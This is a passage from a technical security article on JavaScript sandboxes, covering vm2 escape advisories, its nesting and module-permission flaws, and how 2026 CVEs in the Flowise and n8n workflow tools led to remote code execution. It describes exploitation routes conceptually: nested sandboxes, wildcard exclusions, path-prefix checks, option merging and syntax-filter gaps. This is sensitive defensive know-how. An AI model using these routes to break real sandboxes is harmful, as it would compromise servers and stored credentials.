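*NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) takes a different approach to the same collection. It protects an application from malicious dependencies by running each package in its own `vm` context with only the abilities on an approved list, such as file or network access. Before any package runs, NodeShield removes `process`, `require` and other sensitive objects from the host realm's global scope and keeps them in local variables that code compiled by the host's `Function` cannot see. It does not try to keep every host object away from the package's code.

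An attacker who reaches the host realm therefore finds little there to use. Cornelissen and Balliu tested NodeShield against 29 escapes from SandDriller's paper, including the 15 older ones from vm2, and it stopped 27. The other two only polluted prototypes, which the researchers had excluded from the attacks NodeShield is meant to prevent. A rival tool that also restricts packages failed to stop 11 of the 29.

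The result supports reducing what the host realm contains, which vm2's proxies don't do. It doesn't show that NodeShield is safe for untrusted code. Cornelissen and Balliu designed it for packages whose permissions a developer has reviewed, and for this test they adapted the programs so that NodeShield would not grant the abilities the programs tried to gain. Malicious code in a workflow step that needs the network could still abuse that access. The collection also predates the WebAssembly and Node 26 escapes, and there are no published results for NodeShield against them. Prototype pollution matters more when several customers' code shares a process than when one company runs packages it has chosen.

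### From "immune" to a disclaimer

vm2's early documentation made confident promises. An older README, the introductory page that accompanies the package, said that vm2 ran untrusted code "Securely!" and listed among its features that it "Is immune to all known methods of attacks". The second claim could be true on any day when the maintainers had fixed everything reported so far, and it told a developer nothing about the next day.

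The project was already short of maintainers when AlHamdan and Staicu reported their findings in 2021. Replies came slowly, and at one point the researchers received an offer to take over the package. The main developer, Patrik Simek, discontinued vm2 in July 2023 after another series of escapes. According to HackingPassion, he did so because he could not make it safe.

He later brought it back, though the exact date is unclear. Version 3.10.0 was in use by January 2026, when CVE-2026-22709 became public. By March the README had replaced its old promises with the present disclaimer, in which the maintainers call an airtight sandbox of this kind extremely difficult to build. In early December 2026, the newest entry in GitLab's list covered versions before 3.12.1, the latest release in the list.

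### Forty-five advisories in a year

GitLab's list contains 45 entries for 2026, none for 2025 or 2024, four for 2023 and two for 2022. These counts are minimums because the list is incomplete. It omits CVE-2026-26956, which has a page elsewhere in the same database, and CVE-2023-37903, which one of the 2026 entries discusses.

The total of 45 also includes different kinds of problems. About half concern settings, mainly the permissions that control which modules NodeVM may load and the option to nest one sandbox inside another. Four concern limits on time and memory or ways to crash the application. The remaining 18 or so involve the boundary between the two realms, and some of those do not allow a full escape.

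Closer scrutiny probably explains much of the rise. Researchers had little reason to report flaws in an abandoned package, so the years without advisories are not evidence that it was safe. After Simek returned, reports arrived in groups. A press report on longform.social covers 13 flaws disclosed together, and on 18 May vm2's maintainers published three more advisories within a minute, all crediting the same outside researcher. A single researcher can therefore change the annual count considerably. Many of the flaws were also much older than their advisories, as Socket's tests showed for CVE-2026-26956.

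The maintainers also made scrutiny easier. The repository has a catalogue of known attacks and a numbered list of rules that the code must follow. It also has instructions for Claude, Anthropic's language model, to read the whole catalogue before working on a fix. Outsiders can use the same documents as a checklist, and some clearly did. The reporter of the `cause` flaw compared a rule with the code and found that they didn't match, and another report cites by number a rule that the maintainers wrote only after an earlier fix.

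Better reporting doesn't explain all of the increase, though. The Node 26 escapes depended on engine behaviour that did not exist when vm2 was last active, and at least ten of the 45 entries describe a way round an earlier fix or a gap that the fix left behind. If researchers were only working through a backlog of old mistakes, serious reports should become less frequent as it shrinks, but there was little sign of that by December. The rise from four advisories in 2023 to 45 in 2026 still doesn't mean that vm2 became ten times more dangerous, because the four don't measure how many flaws it had in 2023.

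### When the maintainers still recommend vm2

Simek and vm2's other maintainers still consider vm2 suitable for applications that need close integration with host objects and fast calls that return immediately, which are difficult to provide across separate processes. They say the code should come from a relatively trusted source, such as an internal tool or a plug-in by a vetted author. They also say the application should have other protections around the sandbox, such as restrictions on its network and file access, and that its operators should accept the remaining risk and follow the advisories. For code from completely untrusted sources, they strongly recommend stronger isolation.

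It makes sense to read these as conditions that an application must meet together, although the README does not say so. Otherwise, speed and convenience alone would justify running anybody's code. A company whose own engineers write pricing rules and review each other's work could meet them all, and vm2 would then protect it mainly from accidents. The support desk described earlier could not, because anyone who can open a ticket may influence the code that its report builder runs.

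Even where vm2 is suitable, the application also needs protection from code that uses too much time or memory. vm2's timeout covers only code that runs before the call to the sandbox returns, and NodeVM has no effective timeout. GitLab describes a case in which sandboxed code registered a clean-up function that V8 ran later, outside the time limit, where it could block the whole application. Limiting the size of a single Buffer leaves other ways to fill the memory, and the maintainers also recommend a memory limit on the process or its container.

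## Nested sandboxes and other vm2 settings that remove the isolation

In the vm2 advisories about settings, the proxies may work as designed, but the settings let sandboxed code load a module that gives it additional abilities, often without the developer realising that they do. Nearly all of these settings belong to NodeVM, which blocks all module loading by default, so most of the problems begin when a developer relaxes that default.

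### What nesting permits

NodeVM's `nesting` option, off by default, lets code inside a sandbox create further sandboxes. A plug-in that runs small scripts of its own might need this. With the option on, sandboxed code can load vm2, build an inner NodeVM and choose what the inner sandbox may load.

Most developers would expect the inner sandbox to be at least as restricted as the outer one. If O is the set of modules that the outer sandbox permits, and R is the set that the code requests for the inner one, the two rules are:

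- Expected: inner permissions = O ∩ R, the modules that appear in both sets
- Actual: inner permissions = R

The table shows how both rules apply to three Node modules: `path`, which handles file names; `fs`, which reads and writes files; and `child_process`, which starts other programs.

| Outer sandbox permits | Code requests for the inner sandbox | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
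| Nothing | `child_process` | Nothing | `child_process` |
| `path` | `path`, `fs` | `path` | `path`, `fs` |
| `path`, `fs` | `path` | `path` | `path` |

The rules agree in the last row, so tests with well-behaved code may never reveal the difference.

OSV's *GHSA-8hg8-63c5-gwmx* (2026) traces the behaviour through the source code. With nesting on, vm2 reads the developer's list of permitted modules, then adds itself to the modules that the sandbox can load. A sandbox that permits only `path` can therefore load vm2 as well, and so can one with `require: false`, which is supposed to block every module. The inner sandbox doesn't inherit the outer one's restrictions, so code that requests `child_process` for it can run operating-system commands with the rights of the host process. This complete sandbox escape doesn't depend on any unwrapped host object.

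The behaviour dates from February 2022. A comment in the code warned that scripts could use nesting to load any host module, but it didn't mention that nesting overrode `require: false`.

### The checks in versions 3.11.1 and 3.11.4

Akshat Sinha announced the flaw, CVE-2026-44007, on 5 May 2026. He also passed on the view of vm2's maintainer that nesting remains an escape hatch by design. Version 3.11.1 accordingly left nesting as it was and rejected one combination of settings, `nesting: true` with `require: false`, on the ground that they contradict each other. In shortened form, the constructor did this:

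```js
if (options.nesting === true && options.require === false) {
  throw new VMError("...");
}
const { require: requireOpts = false } = options;  // fills in the default
```

The check runs before the line that fills in the default, so it catches only an explicit `require: false`. If a developer leaves `require` out, its value is still `undefined`, which is not strictly equal to `false`, and vm2 raises no error. The next line then sets it to `false`, which produces the configuration that the check was meant to reject. Leaving `require` out is also the shortest way to turn nesting on.

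This second flaw became CVE-2026-47137, which vm2's maintainers published on 18 May. Corgea's *vm2 has a CVE-2023-37903 patch bypass* reproduces the reporter's two suggested fixes, which were to test for any value that JavaScript treats as false or to move the test below the line that sets the default. Version 3.11.4 went further and required an explicit configuration object, so it rejected `false`, `null`, `undefined` and a missing setting.

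The new check still let an empty array through. It only tested whether `require` had the type "object" and wasn't null, and JavaScript arrays have that type. According to GitLab, vm2 then found no named settings in the array and built a sandbox that could load only vm2. Neither of the reporter's fixes would have caught this, because JavaScript treats an empty array as true.

| Check | What it tested | What got past it | What would have caught that case |
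|---|---|---|---|
| 3.11.1 | Whether `require` was exactly `false` | Leaving `require` out | Testing the value after filling in the default |
| 3.11.4 | Whether `require` had the type "object" and wasn't null | An empty array | Rejecting arrays as well |

Each repair in the last column would have closed one gap, but all of these tests only check how the developer wrote the setting. vm2 rejects some forms because, according to its documentation, they leave a sandbox that can load vm2 and nothing else, which is "a pure escape primitive with no legitimate use". Yet vm2 accepts an empty object, `require: {}`, which also contains no named settings and should therefore produce the same sandbox. A useful check would have tested what code could load through an inner sandbox. Because code can always load anything that way, this amounts to testing whether nesting is on.

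The error message in version 3.11.1 made matters worse. In it, vm2's maintainers advised anyone who wanted nested sandboxes to replace `require: false` with an explicit configuration, such as `require: { builtin: [] }`, so that the trade-off would be visible. An empty list of permitted modules looks at least as strict as `false`, but documentation added in the same release shows a nested sandbox running an operating-system command when the outer sandbox has exactly this configuration. A developer who follows the advice gets an application that starts without an error, but its sandbox is just as open as before.

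"Bypass" is a slightly misleading word for these two flaws, because it is the developer who leaves out the setting or writes the array. Someone who controls only the sandboxed code can't change the outer sandbox's options. However, an application that lets requests override its settings, a concern with the workflow builder Flowise, needs a separate check for that. The guards are better understood as warnings to developers, and the later advisories report cases where those warnings didn't appear.

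For the same reason, the version number is weak evidence that an application is safe. NVD (2026) describes any application that runs untrusted code with nesting on as fully compromised and lists 3.11.1 as the fixed version, but that release fixed the problem for only one spelling. A scanner that compares version numbers will pass an application on the newest release even if nesting is on, so a reviewer also has to search the code for `nesting`.

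The severity scores are also a poor guide. CVE-2026-44007 has a score of 9.1, while OSV's *CVE-2026-47137* (2026) records the maximum of 10.0. In both cases, an attacker who can run code in a nesting sandbox gains control of the host process. The scores differ only because one assessor rated the privileges an attacker must already hold as "high" and the other rated them as "none".

### CVE-2023-37903 is a different flaw

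Several descriptions of CVE-2026-47137 wrongly identify the original nesting flaw as CVE-2023-37903. The error is in the vm2 project's own advisory, and databases copied it from there. GitLab and Corgea repeat it in the titles of their entries, and OSV's record still contained it after an update in late October 2026.

NVD's *CVE-2023-37903 Detail* describes a different flaw, an escape through Node's custom inspect function, which lets an object control how Node prints it. The flaw affected vm2 up to version 3.9.19 and had no patch at the time. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-37903* (2023), links it to GitHub advisory GHSA-g644-9gfx-q4q4. The nesting flaw is GitHub advisory GHSA-8hg8-63c5-gwmx, which OSV matches to CVE-2026-44007.

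The wrong number could mislead a team that tracks vulnerabilities by CVE. If the team addressed CVE-2023-37903 in 2023, for instance by blocking the inspect function, it might think it had already dealt with nesting.

### Should the option exist?

In their documentation, the maintainers tell developers who turn nesting on that they have "effectively granted the sandbox the same trust level you have". They reserve the option for trusted code that needs a fresh global object or controlled timeouts for reasons other than security. Timeouts are a weaker reason than they seem, because they don't work in NodeVM, although an inner sandbox of the simpler VM type can have one.

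The developer has to enable nesting, but according to the advisory for CVE-2026-44007, the problem is not purely misconfiguration, because anyone would expect `require: false` to block everything.

The `nesting` option removes vm2's only layer of isolation. Because vm2 is offered as a sandbox for untrusted code, its users will read the name as one sandbox inside another, with two layers of restriction. The option also sits in the same list as options that merely adjust the sandbox, such as the one that chooses a compiler. The best reason to keep it is backward compatibility, since some applications use it to run their own trusted scripts, and removing it would break them without protecting anyone.

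The intersection rule would be the better design. An inner sandbox could check each module request against the outer sandbox's permissions too, and load the module only if both allowed it. The design would have to account for the ways around module permissions described below, but the option would then do what its name suggests. If the maintainers keep the present behaviour, they should rename the option, because it can't be safe with the untrusted code the library is made to run. A name such as `unsafeFullHostAccess` would probably prevent more accidents than another test of the `require` setting.

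Until that changes, a reviewer who finds `nesting: true` should treat the code inside as unsandboxed. An application that needs separate sandboxes for several scripts can create them side by side from the host, each with permissions fixed by the developer.

### Wildcards with exclusions

NodeVM's `require.builtin` setting lists the Node modules that sandboxed code may load. It accepts `*` for all of them, and a developer can then exclude some by name:

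```js
require: { builtin: ["*", "-fs", "-child_process"] }
```

This is a denylist, although it looks like a list of permissions. It fails whenever a forbidden ability is available under a name that the developer didn't exclude, and in 2026 researchers found several such names:

- With `fs` excluded, sandboxed code could still load `fs/promises`, a second interface to the same files, and write to the host's disk.
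- With `http`, `net` and the other public network modules excluded, it could load Node's internal modules `_http_client` and `_http_server`. vm2's advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-47139, warns that code could contact internal services and administration panels that only the host process should reach.
- Excluding `node:child_process`, the longer official name of `child_process`, had no effect at all. vm2 converted the long name to the short one when code asked for a module, but not when it read the developer's exclusions.

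Other modules can load modules the developer excluded. GCVE's *GHSA-947F-4V7F-X2V8* (2026) covers the `module` module, which contains Node's loading function. In CVE-2026-47140, `process` provided a similar function. The same CVE covers `inspector/promises`, which let sandboxed code evaluate JavaScript in the host process through Node's debugging interface, even though vm2 already blocked `inspector`.

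vm2 keeps its own list of modules that it considers too dangerous to expose, whatever the developer's settings. These discoveries made it longer. The reporter of CVE-2026-47140 suggested blocking whole families, so that a ban on `inspector` would cover everything beneath it, and the reporter of the network flaw proposed leaving underscored internal modules out of the wildcard. Both would be improvements, but the next release of Node may add a module that belongs to no existing family, and the wildcard will admit it.

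According to GitLab, the built-in list lacked `child_process` until version 3.12.1. The maintainers had documented the omission as intentional, because some applications use the wildcard for code they trust, and advised developers to treat the wildcard as "a non-sandbox configuration". For untrusted code, the setting should name only the few modules the code needs, with no wildcard or exclusions.

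### Paths compared by their first characters

Sandboxed code can also load packages and files that aren't part of Node, if the developer permits it. vm2 then has to decide whether a requested file lies inside a permitted folder. Comparing the beginning of the path as text gives the wrong answer when one folder's name begins with another's:

```js
const allowed = "/plugins/tax";
const requested = "/plugins/tax-extra/index.js";

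requested.startsWith(allowed);         // true, but it is another folder
requested.startsWith(allowed + "/");   // false
```

vm2 made this mistake in more than one place. GitLab describes a check that treated the package `foo2` as part of the permitted package `foo`. In CVE-2026-100721 the same error led to code execution in the host process. OffSeq's threat database (2026) sets out the conditions. The application must use a custom resolver, a function supplied by the developer that finds modules, and must load external modules in the host realm. The sequence is then:

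1. Sandboxed code loads a permitted module through the resolver.
2. vm2 records the module's location as a pattern for permitted paths, without marking where the folder's name ends.
3. The code requests a file from a neighbouring folder whose name starts the same way, and the path matches the pattern.
4. vm2 loads the file with the host's own `require`. The file's code runs in the host process before vm2 can put a proxy around the result.

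The score is 9.0, and the attack is rated as complex. The attacker needs a neighbouring folder with a suitable name and useful code in it, which is unlikely in a directory that only the developers control. In a plug-in directory where customers upload packages, the attacker may be able to choose the folder's name.

Adding the separator isn't enough if the folder contains symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point somewhere else. GCVE's *GHSA-CP6G-6699-WX9C* (2026) describes how vm2 checked the path as written, while Node followed the link when it loaded the file. A link inside the permitted folder could therefore lead to a module outside it. The check has to find the file's real location before comparing it with the permitted folder.

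In another case on GitLab's list, vm2 didn't compare package names exactly when the application had a custom resolver, so allowing `left-pad`, a small text-formatting package, also allowed packages with similar names.

### External modules without a root folder

The setting `require.external` controls access to packages and local files, and `require.root` limits that access to a folder. If `root` is omitted, vm2 allows every path on the disk. vm2 also loads external modules in the host realm by default. Together, these defaults let sandboxed code load any JavaScript module that the application can read and run it outside the sandbox.

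The attacker doesn't have to upload anything, because vm2 itself is already installed. Snyk's *Remote Code Execution (RCE) Affecting vm2 package* (2026) explains that sandboxed code could load vm2 from the application's folder of installed packages, obtain its classes without proxies, and create an unrestricted inner NodeVM. This gave the code the same access that nesting provides, even though the `nesting` option was off.

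Setting `root` to the application's folder, as one of the quick examples in vm2's documentation does, didn't help, because installed packages normally sit in its `node_modules` subfolder and sandboxed code could still load vm2 from there. Snyk lists 3.11.7 as the fixed version. vm2's command-line tool also used the dangerous defaults and, according to GitLab's entry for it, provided no isolation. A developer who used the tool to try out a suspicious script could have run part of that script in the host process.

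A safer configuration keeps the permitted modules in their own folder, points `root` at it, and names each package. Setting `require.context` to `sandbox` makes vm2 load these modules inside the sandbox's realm, though all but one of Node's built-in modules still come from the host. The option that admits the dependencies of permitted packages should stay off unless the developer has reviewed those dependencies too, because once vm2 loads a dependency for one module, any other module can request it.

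### Permitted modules that act on the whole process

A short, exact list can still be too generous. vm2 makes each built-in module read-only before passing it to the sandbox, which prevents code from replacing the module's functions. The functions themselves run in the host process and can change things that the whole application shares. These cases come from GitLab's list, except the last, which is part of vm2's advisory for CVE-2026-47141:

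| Module | A harmless reason to permit it | What sandboxed code could do |
|---|---|---|
| `https` | Calling a web service | Receive the details and the live connection of the application's own requests |
| `tls` | Opening an encrypted connection | Replace the certificate authorities that the application trusts |
| `crypto` | Computing a hash | Load a native library, meaning compiled machine code, into the process |
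| `node:sqlite` | Querying a small database | Load a native library as a database extension |
| `zlib` | Compressing data | Read and alter memory that belongs to other parts of the application |
| `diagnostics_channel` | Tracing slow requests | Read the application's HTTP requests, including login tokens |

Some of these attacks have further requirements. Loading a native library requires a suitable file on the disk, which a malicious plug-in could include. Replacing the certificate authorities works only on versions of Node that have a function for it. The attack through `https` works only if the application makes its own requests in the same process. Most applications built on language models do, since they call a model provider and attach a key to each request.

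vm2's documentation warns that a sandbox becomes more fragile with every module a developer allows. The table suggests a more specific rule. Before permitting a module, a reviewer should go through all its functions, looking for any that start a program, load a file as code, or change something that the rest of the process uses. Few developers will do this for `crypto` when all they want is a hash. They can instead write a host function that takes a text and returns its hash, and give the sandbox that function alone. vm2 also lets them substitute a module of their own for a built-in one. Either way, sandboxed code gets one operation instead of the whole module, though the function still reaches it through a proxy and depends on the proxy to hold.

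Testing the finished configuration is more reliable than reading it, because names, defaults and exclusions interact in unexpected ways. Node can list its built-in modules. A test can start a sandbox with the production settings, request every module on the list under both its short name and its `node:` name, and fail if any unapproved module loads. It should also request vm2, which isn't on Node's list, and a file outside the permitted folder. The team should run the test whenever it upgrades Node or vm2.

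## Flowise: custom code in a builder of language-model workflows

Flowise is an open-source program for building chatbots and agents by connecting boxes on a screen. It used some of the vm2 settings just described and added mistakes of its own. The project launched in April 2023 and had more than 47,000 stars on GitHub when it announced its purchase by the software company Workday. Many organisations run it on their own servers. *Hackers exploit a critical Flowise flaw affecting thousands of AI workflows* (CSO Online, 2026) reported that close to 15,000 installations were exposed on the public internet in April, when attackers were already exploiting a flaw in the component that connects agents to outside tools.

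### Where the JavaScript ran

Flowise users can write JavaScript in a Custom Function node or in a Custom Tool, which a model can call. The editor sends a custom function to `/api/v1/node-custom-function`, and the server runs it and returns the result. Other programs can send code to the same endpoint with an API key.

Flowise sends the code to E2B, a commercial service that runs code on remote machines, if the operator has set an E2B key as an environment variable. Otherwise it runs the code in the host process, inside its own fork of vm2. CIRCL's *FlowiseAI* (2026), an advisory in the database of Luxembourg's computer incident centre, describes this as a silent fallback and the usual case. Flowise's documentation page *Environment Variables* doesn't list the E2B key, so an operator could read the whole page without learning that there is an alternative to vm2.

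*Cruising for Shells in Flowise* (Jahnke, Alex and Jia, 2026), from the security firm elttam, reports that Flowise 3.1.1 used version 3.9.25 of the fork, which was still vulnerable to CVE-2026-22709, the promise escape described earlier. Flowise had disabled `eval` and WebAssembly inside the sandbox and allowed three outside packages by default. It replaced axios and node-fetch, which make web requests, with restricted versions, but allowed moment, which formats dates, unchanged.

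Four flaws from 2026 led from this arrangement to remote code execution:

| Flaw | What failed | Access the attacker needed | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-46442 | The permission check on the custom-function address, then vm2 | Any login or API key | Up to 3.1.1 | 3.1.2 |
| CVE-2026-69253 | A web address pasted into source code, then a permitted library | A login | Before 3.1.3 | 3.1.3 |
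| CVE-2026-69254 | The limits on loading files, then defaults that a caller could override | Any login or API key | Before 3.1.3 | 3.1.3 |
| CVE-2026-73483 | A permitted library that starts programs | A login with access to the custom-function address; from 3.0.8, the operator must also have changed a setting | Up to 3.1.2 | 3.1.3 |

### A missing permission check

Flowise checked that each caller of the custom-function address had a valid login or API key, but not that the caller had permission to run code. It did check permissions at other sensitive addresses, such as the one for saving workflows, where a user needed permission to create or update them. If a company had issued an API key so that its website could pass visitors' questions to a chatbot, anyone who got hold of that key could also run JavaScript on the company's server.

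The reporter of CVE-2026-46442 escaped vm2 using a host error that arrived through an `async` function, apparently the same route as CVE-2026-22709. An up-to-date vm2 would therefore have stopped the published attack, but the same callers could still have reached the address and used a later vm2 escape.

Some attacks on Flowise didn't require escaping the sandbox. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70471* explains that Flowise gave every custom function all the variables in the workspace, some of them read live from the server's environment. A caller with any API key could have the function return these variables, including any passwords or cloud keys stored in them. Running the function remotely wouldn't prevent this if Flowise sent it the same variables.

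### A web address pasted into a program

Flowise lets one workflow call another. Three components did this by writing a short JavaScript program and running it in vm2. The program needed the address of the Flowise server, which a workflow's author could change, and Flowise pasted that address between quotation marks. In simplified form:

```js
// Before: the address becomes part of the program
run(`fetch("${baseURL}/api/v1/prediction")`);

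// After: the program is constant and the address is data
run(`fetch($baseURL + "/api/v1/prediction")`, { $baseURL: baseURL });
```

This is the same mistake as pasting Ada's name into a template. An address containing a quotation mark could end the string early, and vm2 would run whatever followed as code. Flowise checked that the setting was a valid URL, but JavaScript's URL parser accepts almost any character after a `#`, and Flowise then pasted in the original text.

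Flowise also pasted the identifier of the workflow to call into the program, but only after checking that it was a UUID, a fixed format of digits, letters and hyphens that leaves no room for code. Flowise already passed the body of the request as data, so only the address had neither protection. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-69253*, version 3.1.3 passes the address as data and checks it more strictly.

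### Why updating vm2 did not close elttam's report

Code injected through the address still ran inside vm2, so an attacker also needed a sandbox escape. The escape elttam found used the moment library.

moment can load a file of month names and other date formats for a given language. In 2022 its maintainers fixed a flaw, CVE-2022-24785, that let a language name containing a folder path load some other file. The fix rejects names with slashes in them, but it does so by calling a method that belongs to the name itself. That works for ordinary strings. Code in a sandbox can pass an object with its own version of the method, one that approves everything, and moment then loads the file outside the sandbox. The attacker could put a suitable file on the disk beforehand with Flowise's own document upload.

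A version check would not have flagged the moment library, because Flowise used a release that included the 2022 fix. The fix protects applications that pass untrusted text to the library, but it was never meant to withstand hostile code that calls the library directly. Anyone who allows a library inside an in-process sandbox has to ask whether the library's checks still work when the caller controls the objects they examine.

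elttam reported the escape on 10 April 2026, using an ordinary custom function. Flowise's developers blamed the outdated vm2 and closed the report. Meanwhile they had changed the development version so that custom functions would run only in E2B. To show that the problem remained, the researchers needed another way into vm2, and they found it in the three components, whose code asked for vm2 even on a server with an E2B key. Their second report, dated 11 April, is the advisory for CVE-2026-69253. It appears in OSV's *Flowise Sandbox Escape to RCE* (2026) with a note that patching vm2 would not resolve the issue.

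### Safe defaults that a caller could override

Flowise ran all custom code through one helper function, which started from a safe set of vm2 options and then merged in any options supplied by its caller. Where the two disagreed, the caller's options won:

```js
// What Flowise did, simplified
const merged = { ...safeDefaults, ...callerOptions };

// Safer: accept only the setting that callers need
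const limited = {
  ...safeDefaults,
  timeout: callerOptions.timeout ?? safeDefaults.timeout
};
```

Reversing the order of the merge would not have been enough. The safe defaults would then have overridden the caller's values for the same options, but a caller could still have added an option that the defaults didn't set, such as vm2's `nesting`.

A web request could supply only the code of a custom function, not the vm2 options. Corgea's *Flowise* sets out how an attacker reached them anyway:

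1. The custom function loaded the file containing Flowise's helper by giving its full path on the disk, which bypassed the list of permitted packages.
2. It called the helper and asked for a second sandbox with all of Node's built-in modules.
3. Code in the second sandbox loaded `child_process` and ran commands on the server.

The first step, loading the helper, did at least as much damage as the merge named in the advisory's title. Flowise's vm2 options set no root folder, so sandboxed code could load other application files into the host realm too. If Flowise had fixed the merge without restricting file access, an attacker could still have looked for another useful file.

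A newer vm2 would have helped only a little. The stricter wildcard in version 3.12.1 would probably have blocked the published version of the third step, but the attacker would still have controlled the other options of the second sandbox.

Corgea gives the affected versions as 3.0.5 to 3.1.1, which was the newest release when the reporter tested. GitLab's *CVE-2026-69254* (2026) lists all versions before 3.1.3, which is the range to act on. An operator who installed 3.1.2 to fix the missing permission check was still exposed to this flaw.

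The official Docker image ran Flowise as root, the account with full rights inside the container. An attacker could therefore read the key that decrypts all stored credentials and the key that signs login tokens, and use the signing key to log in as any user. Flowise keeps the decryption key in a local file by default. It can keep that key in Amazon's secrets service instead, but the host process still has to be able to fetch it.

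### A permitted library that starts programs

Puppeteer is a library that controls the Chromium browser, and people use it to collect text from web pages. When Puppeteer launches the browser, it lets the caller choose which program to run and with what arguments. According to the security company Rapid7, a custom function that could load Puppeteer could therefore run any program on the server. Puppeteer launched the program from the host process, where vm2's restrictions didn't apply. Even when that program was Chromium, an attacker could use it to open files on the server's disk.

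No vm2 update would have stopped the attack, because it used Puppeteer's normal features. Researchers had described an escape through the same library in 2025 (CVE-2025-26319), and Flowise responded by removing Puppeteer from the packages available by default. From version 3.0.8, the attack worked only if the operator had set `ALLOW_BUILTIN_DEP=true`.

The setting permits all the packages that Flowise itself depends on, including Puppeteer, although its name suggests Node's built-in modules. Flowise's documentation offers it as one of two remedies for a "Cannot find module" error, but recommends the other, naming the packages individually. The documentation also warns that Puppeteer may introduce vulnerabilities. An operator who wanted one small text-parsing package could easily have allowed them all because it was quicker.

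### Should remote execution have been the default?

For a short time in April 2026, Flowise's development version required an E2B key to run custom functions. The developers reversed the change after elttam confirmed that its sandbox escape still worked, and they eventually kept vm2 and removed moment from the permitted packages. elttam had recommended isolated-vm, a library that gives untrusted code a separate JavaScript heap.

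Making E2B the default would have prevented more than the individual fixes did. With custom functions running on a remote machine, three of the four attacks would not have reached Flowise's files or keys. The fourth, which used the pasted address, would have kept working until Flowise also moved the three remaining components. Updating vm2 would have fully stopped only the published attack for CVE-2026-46442.

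A maintainer still has reasons to hesitate. Every self-hosted installation without a key would lose its custom functions at the next upgrade. Each operator would have to open an account with another company, E2B, and pay for it. E2B's free plan includes a one-time credit of $100, and the next plan costs $150 a month plus usage. Many people host Flowise themselves to keep their data in-house, and they would be sending some of it to an outside service. A function that queries a database on the company's internal network would probably stop working too.

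These are good objections to requiring E2B, but they don't justify silently falling back to vm2. The advisory for CVE-2026-46442 recommended refusing to run the code when no key is present. Flowise could have done that and added a separate setting for operators who knowingly accept the risk of vm2. It later did much the same for connections to outside tools, where operators must now opt in to the mode that starts local programs.

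A separate container on the operator's own machines would have met most of the objections about cost and privacy. Retool's *Self-hosted deployments require a container running the code-executor service* announced that workflows would need such a container, after the company learned of a sandbox escape. Self-hosted customers had to run one more container, but their code and data stayed on their own network. Cohen and Fogel's comparison places Retool's evaluator beside its keys, so it doesn't seem to reflect this change.

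Moving the JavaScript elsewhere would not have been enough to make Flowise safe. Jahnke and colleagues found six ways to run code on the server, and only one went through the JavaScript sandbox. Another used a component that ran Python after checking it against a list of forbidden words. Flowise lengthened the list, the researchers got past it again, and the developers eventually deleted the component. The other four, which a search for `eval` would not have found, exploited ordinary settings that let a user choose environment variables for a program that Flowise started, name a file for a database library to load as code, or choose where on the disk to write a database.

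### What the last release does

Flowise (2026) announced that development would stop on 27 July, the repository would become a read-only archive on 10 August, and support would end on 31 August. The team said that developers were turning to coding agents, and it invited users to maintain their own copies of the code.

The newest release the advisories mention is 3.1.4, which Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting flowise package* (2026) lists as the fix for another missing permission check. This release almost certainly still runs custom functions in the vm2 fork when there is no E2B key. Jahnke and colleagues described that as the outcome on 3 August, a week after the freeze. They found no escape through the two packages still permitted by default, but they advise against relying on vm2. They had also bypassed the fix for one of their other attacks, and Flowise had postponed a repair.

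Anyone still running Flowise is therefore responsible for maintaining a vm2 fork. A team that can't do that should set an E2B key or run custom functions in its own container, and check that the three components that explicitly specify vm2 no longer use it. Until then, the team should assume that anyone who can submit a custom function can read every credential stored in Flowise.

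## Filtering JavaScript by its syntax: n8n's expression sandbox

vm2 runs untrusted code and tries to control which objects the code can touch. n8n took a different approach to the expressions in its workflows. It rewrote each expression before running it, so that a dangerous name in the text would lead to something harmless. This filter was n8n's default protection until August 2026, and researchers had got past it repeatedly since the previous December.

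n8n needed the filter because of the way it runs expressions. According to JFrog's *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, it passes the text between double curly braces to the host's Function constructor, which vm2 tries to keep out of reach. The compiled code runs in the host process, without a separate realm or proxies around it, so n8n has to make it safe beforehand.

### One expression from text to result

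Suppose a workflow greets customers in their own language:

`{{ $json.greetings[$json.language] }}`

Here `$json` is the record that the previous step produced. It holds the customer's language and a set of greetings. Cohen and Fogel describe how n8n's filter, a package called tournament, handles an expression like this:

1. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, the structured form of the code, made of typed nodes. Each property lookup becomes a node of type MemberExpression. The words `$json`, `greetings` and `language` become Identifier nodes beneath those lookups.
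2. A component called VariablePolyfill visits every identifier and uses the type of its parent node to decide whether it is a variable. Both occurrences of `$json` are variables, so VariablePolyfill turns them into lookups in a data object that n8n supplies. The other two words are property names and stay as they are.
3. Other components reject forbidden property names, such as `constructor`, and add a check wherever the code will work out a property's name while running. n8n then compiles the result.
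4. The function runs. If the customer's language is `fr`, the check accepts that name and the expression returns "Bonjour".

```js
// What the workflow's author wrote
$json.greetings[$json.language]

// What n8n compiles, simplified
data.$json.greetings[sanitize(data.$json.language)]
```

An author who writes `process` gets `data.process`, which doesn't exist, instead of Node's object for the running program. But in `$json.process`, the word may be a field name in the user's data, and rewriting it would break the expression. VariablePolyfill therefore needs a correct rule for every kind of parent node that can contain a name.

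### The December escapes and n8n's nine fixes

Cohen and Fogel reported their first escape on 21 December 2025. It combined a template literal that calls a function without parentheses, an arrow function (JavaScript's shorthand for a function) and V8's option to replace the code that formats stack traces. n8n released a patch within 48 hours. On 24 December the researchers bypassed the patch by using `Object.defineProperty`, a standard function that changes how a property behaves, to tamper with prototypes.

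CVE-2026-25049, which has a severity score of 9.4, covers both escapes and a third that the independent researcher fatihhcelik describes in *n8n RCE(s)*. The researcher first found an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-68613, in which the keyword `this` inside a function exposed Node's real `process` object, and then found a way around n8n's fix.

In January n8n responded with version 2.4.0, which contained nine security fixes. They added checks on prototypes and on the use of `this`, and forbade more names. That month JFrog published another escape, CVE-2026-1470, based on JavaScript's old `with` statement, which changes where the language looks up a name. n8n didn't fix it on that release line until 2.4.5, so the nine earlier fixes had not stopped it.

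### A name that slipped through at compilation

In February Cohen and Fogel found an escape that used spread syntax, which copies the contents of one list or object into another. For example, `[...oldOrders, newOrder]` makes a list of the old orders plus the new one. In the syntax tree, the parent of `oldOrders` is a node of type SpreadElement. VariablePolyfill had rules for 25 types of parent but none for SpreadElement, so it left any name in that position unchanged. If an author put the name of one of Node's global objects there, the compiled code received the real object and could use it to run commands on the server.

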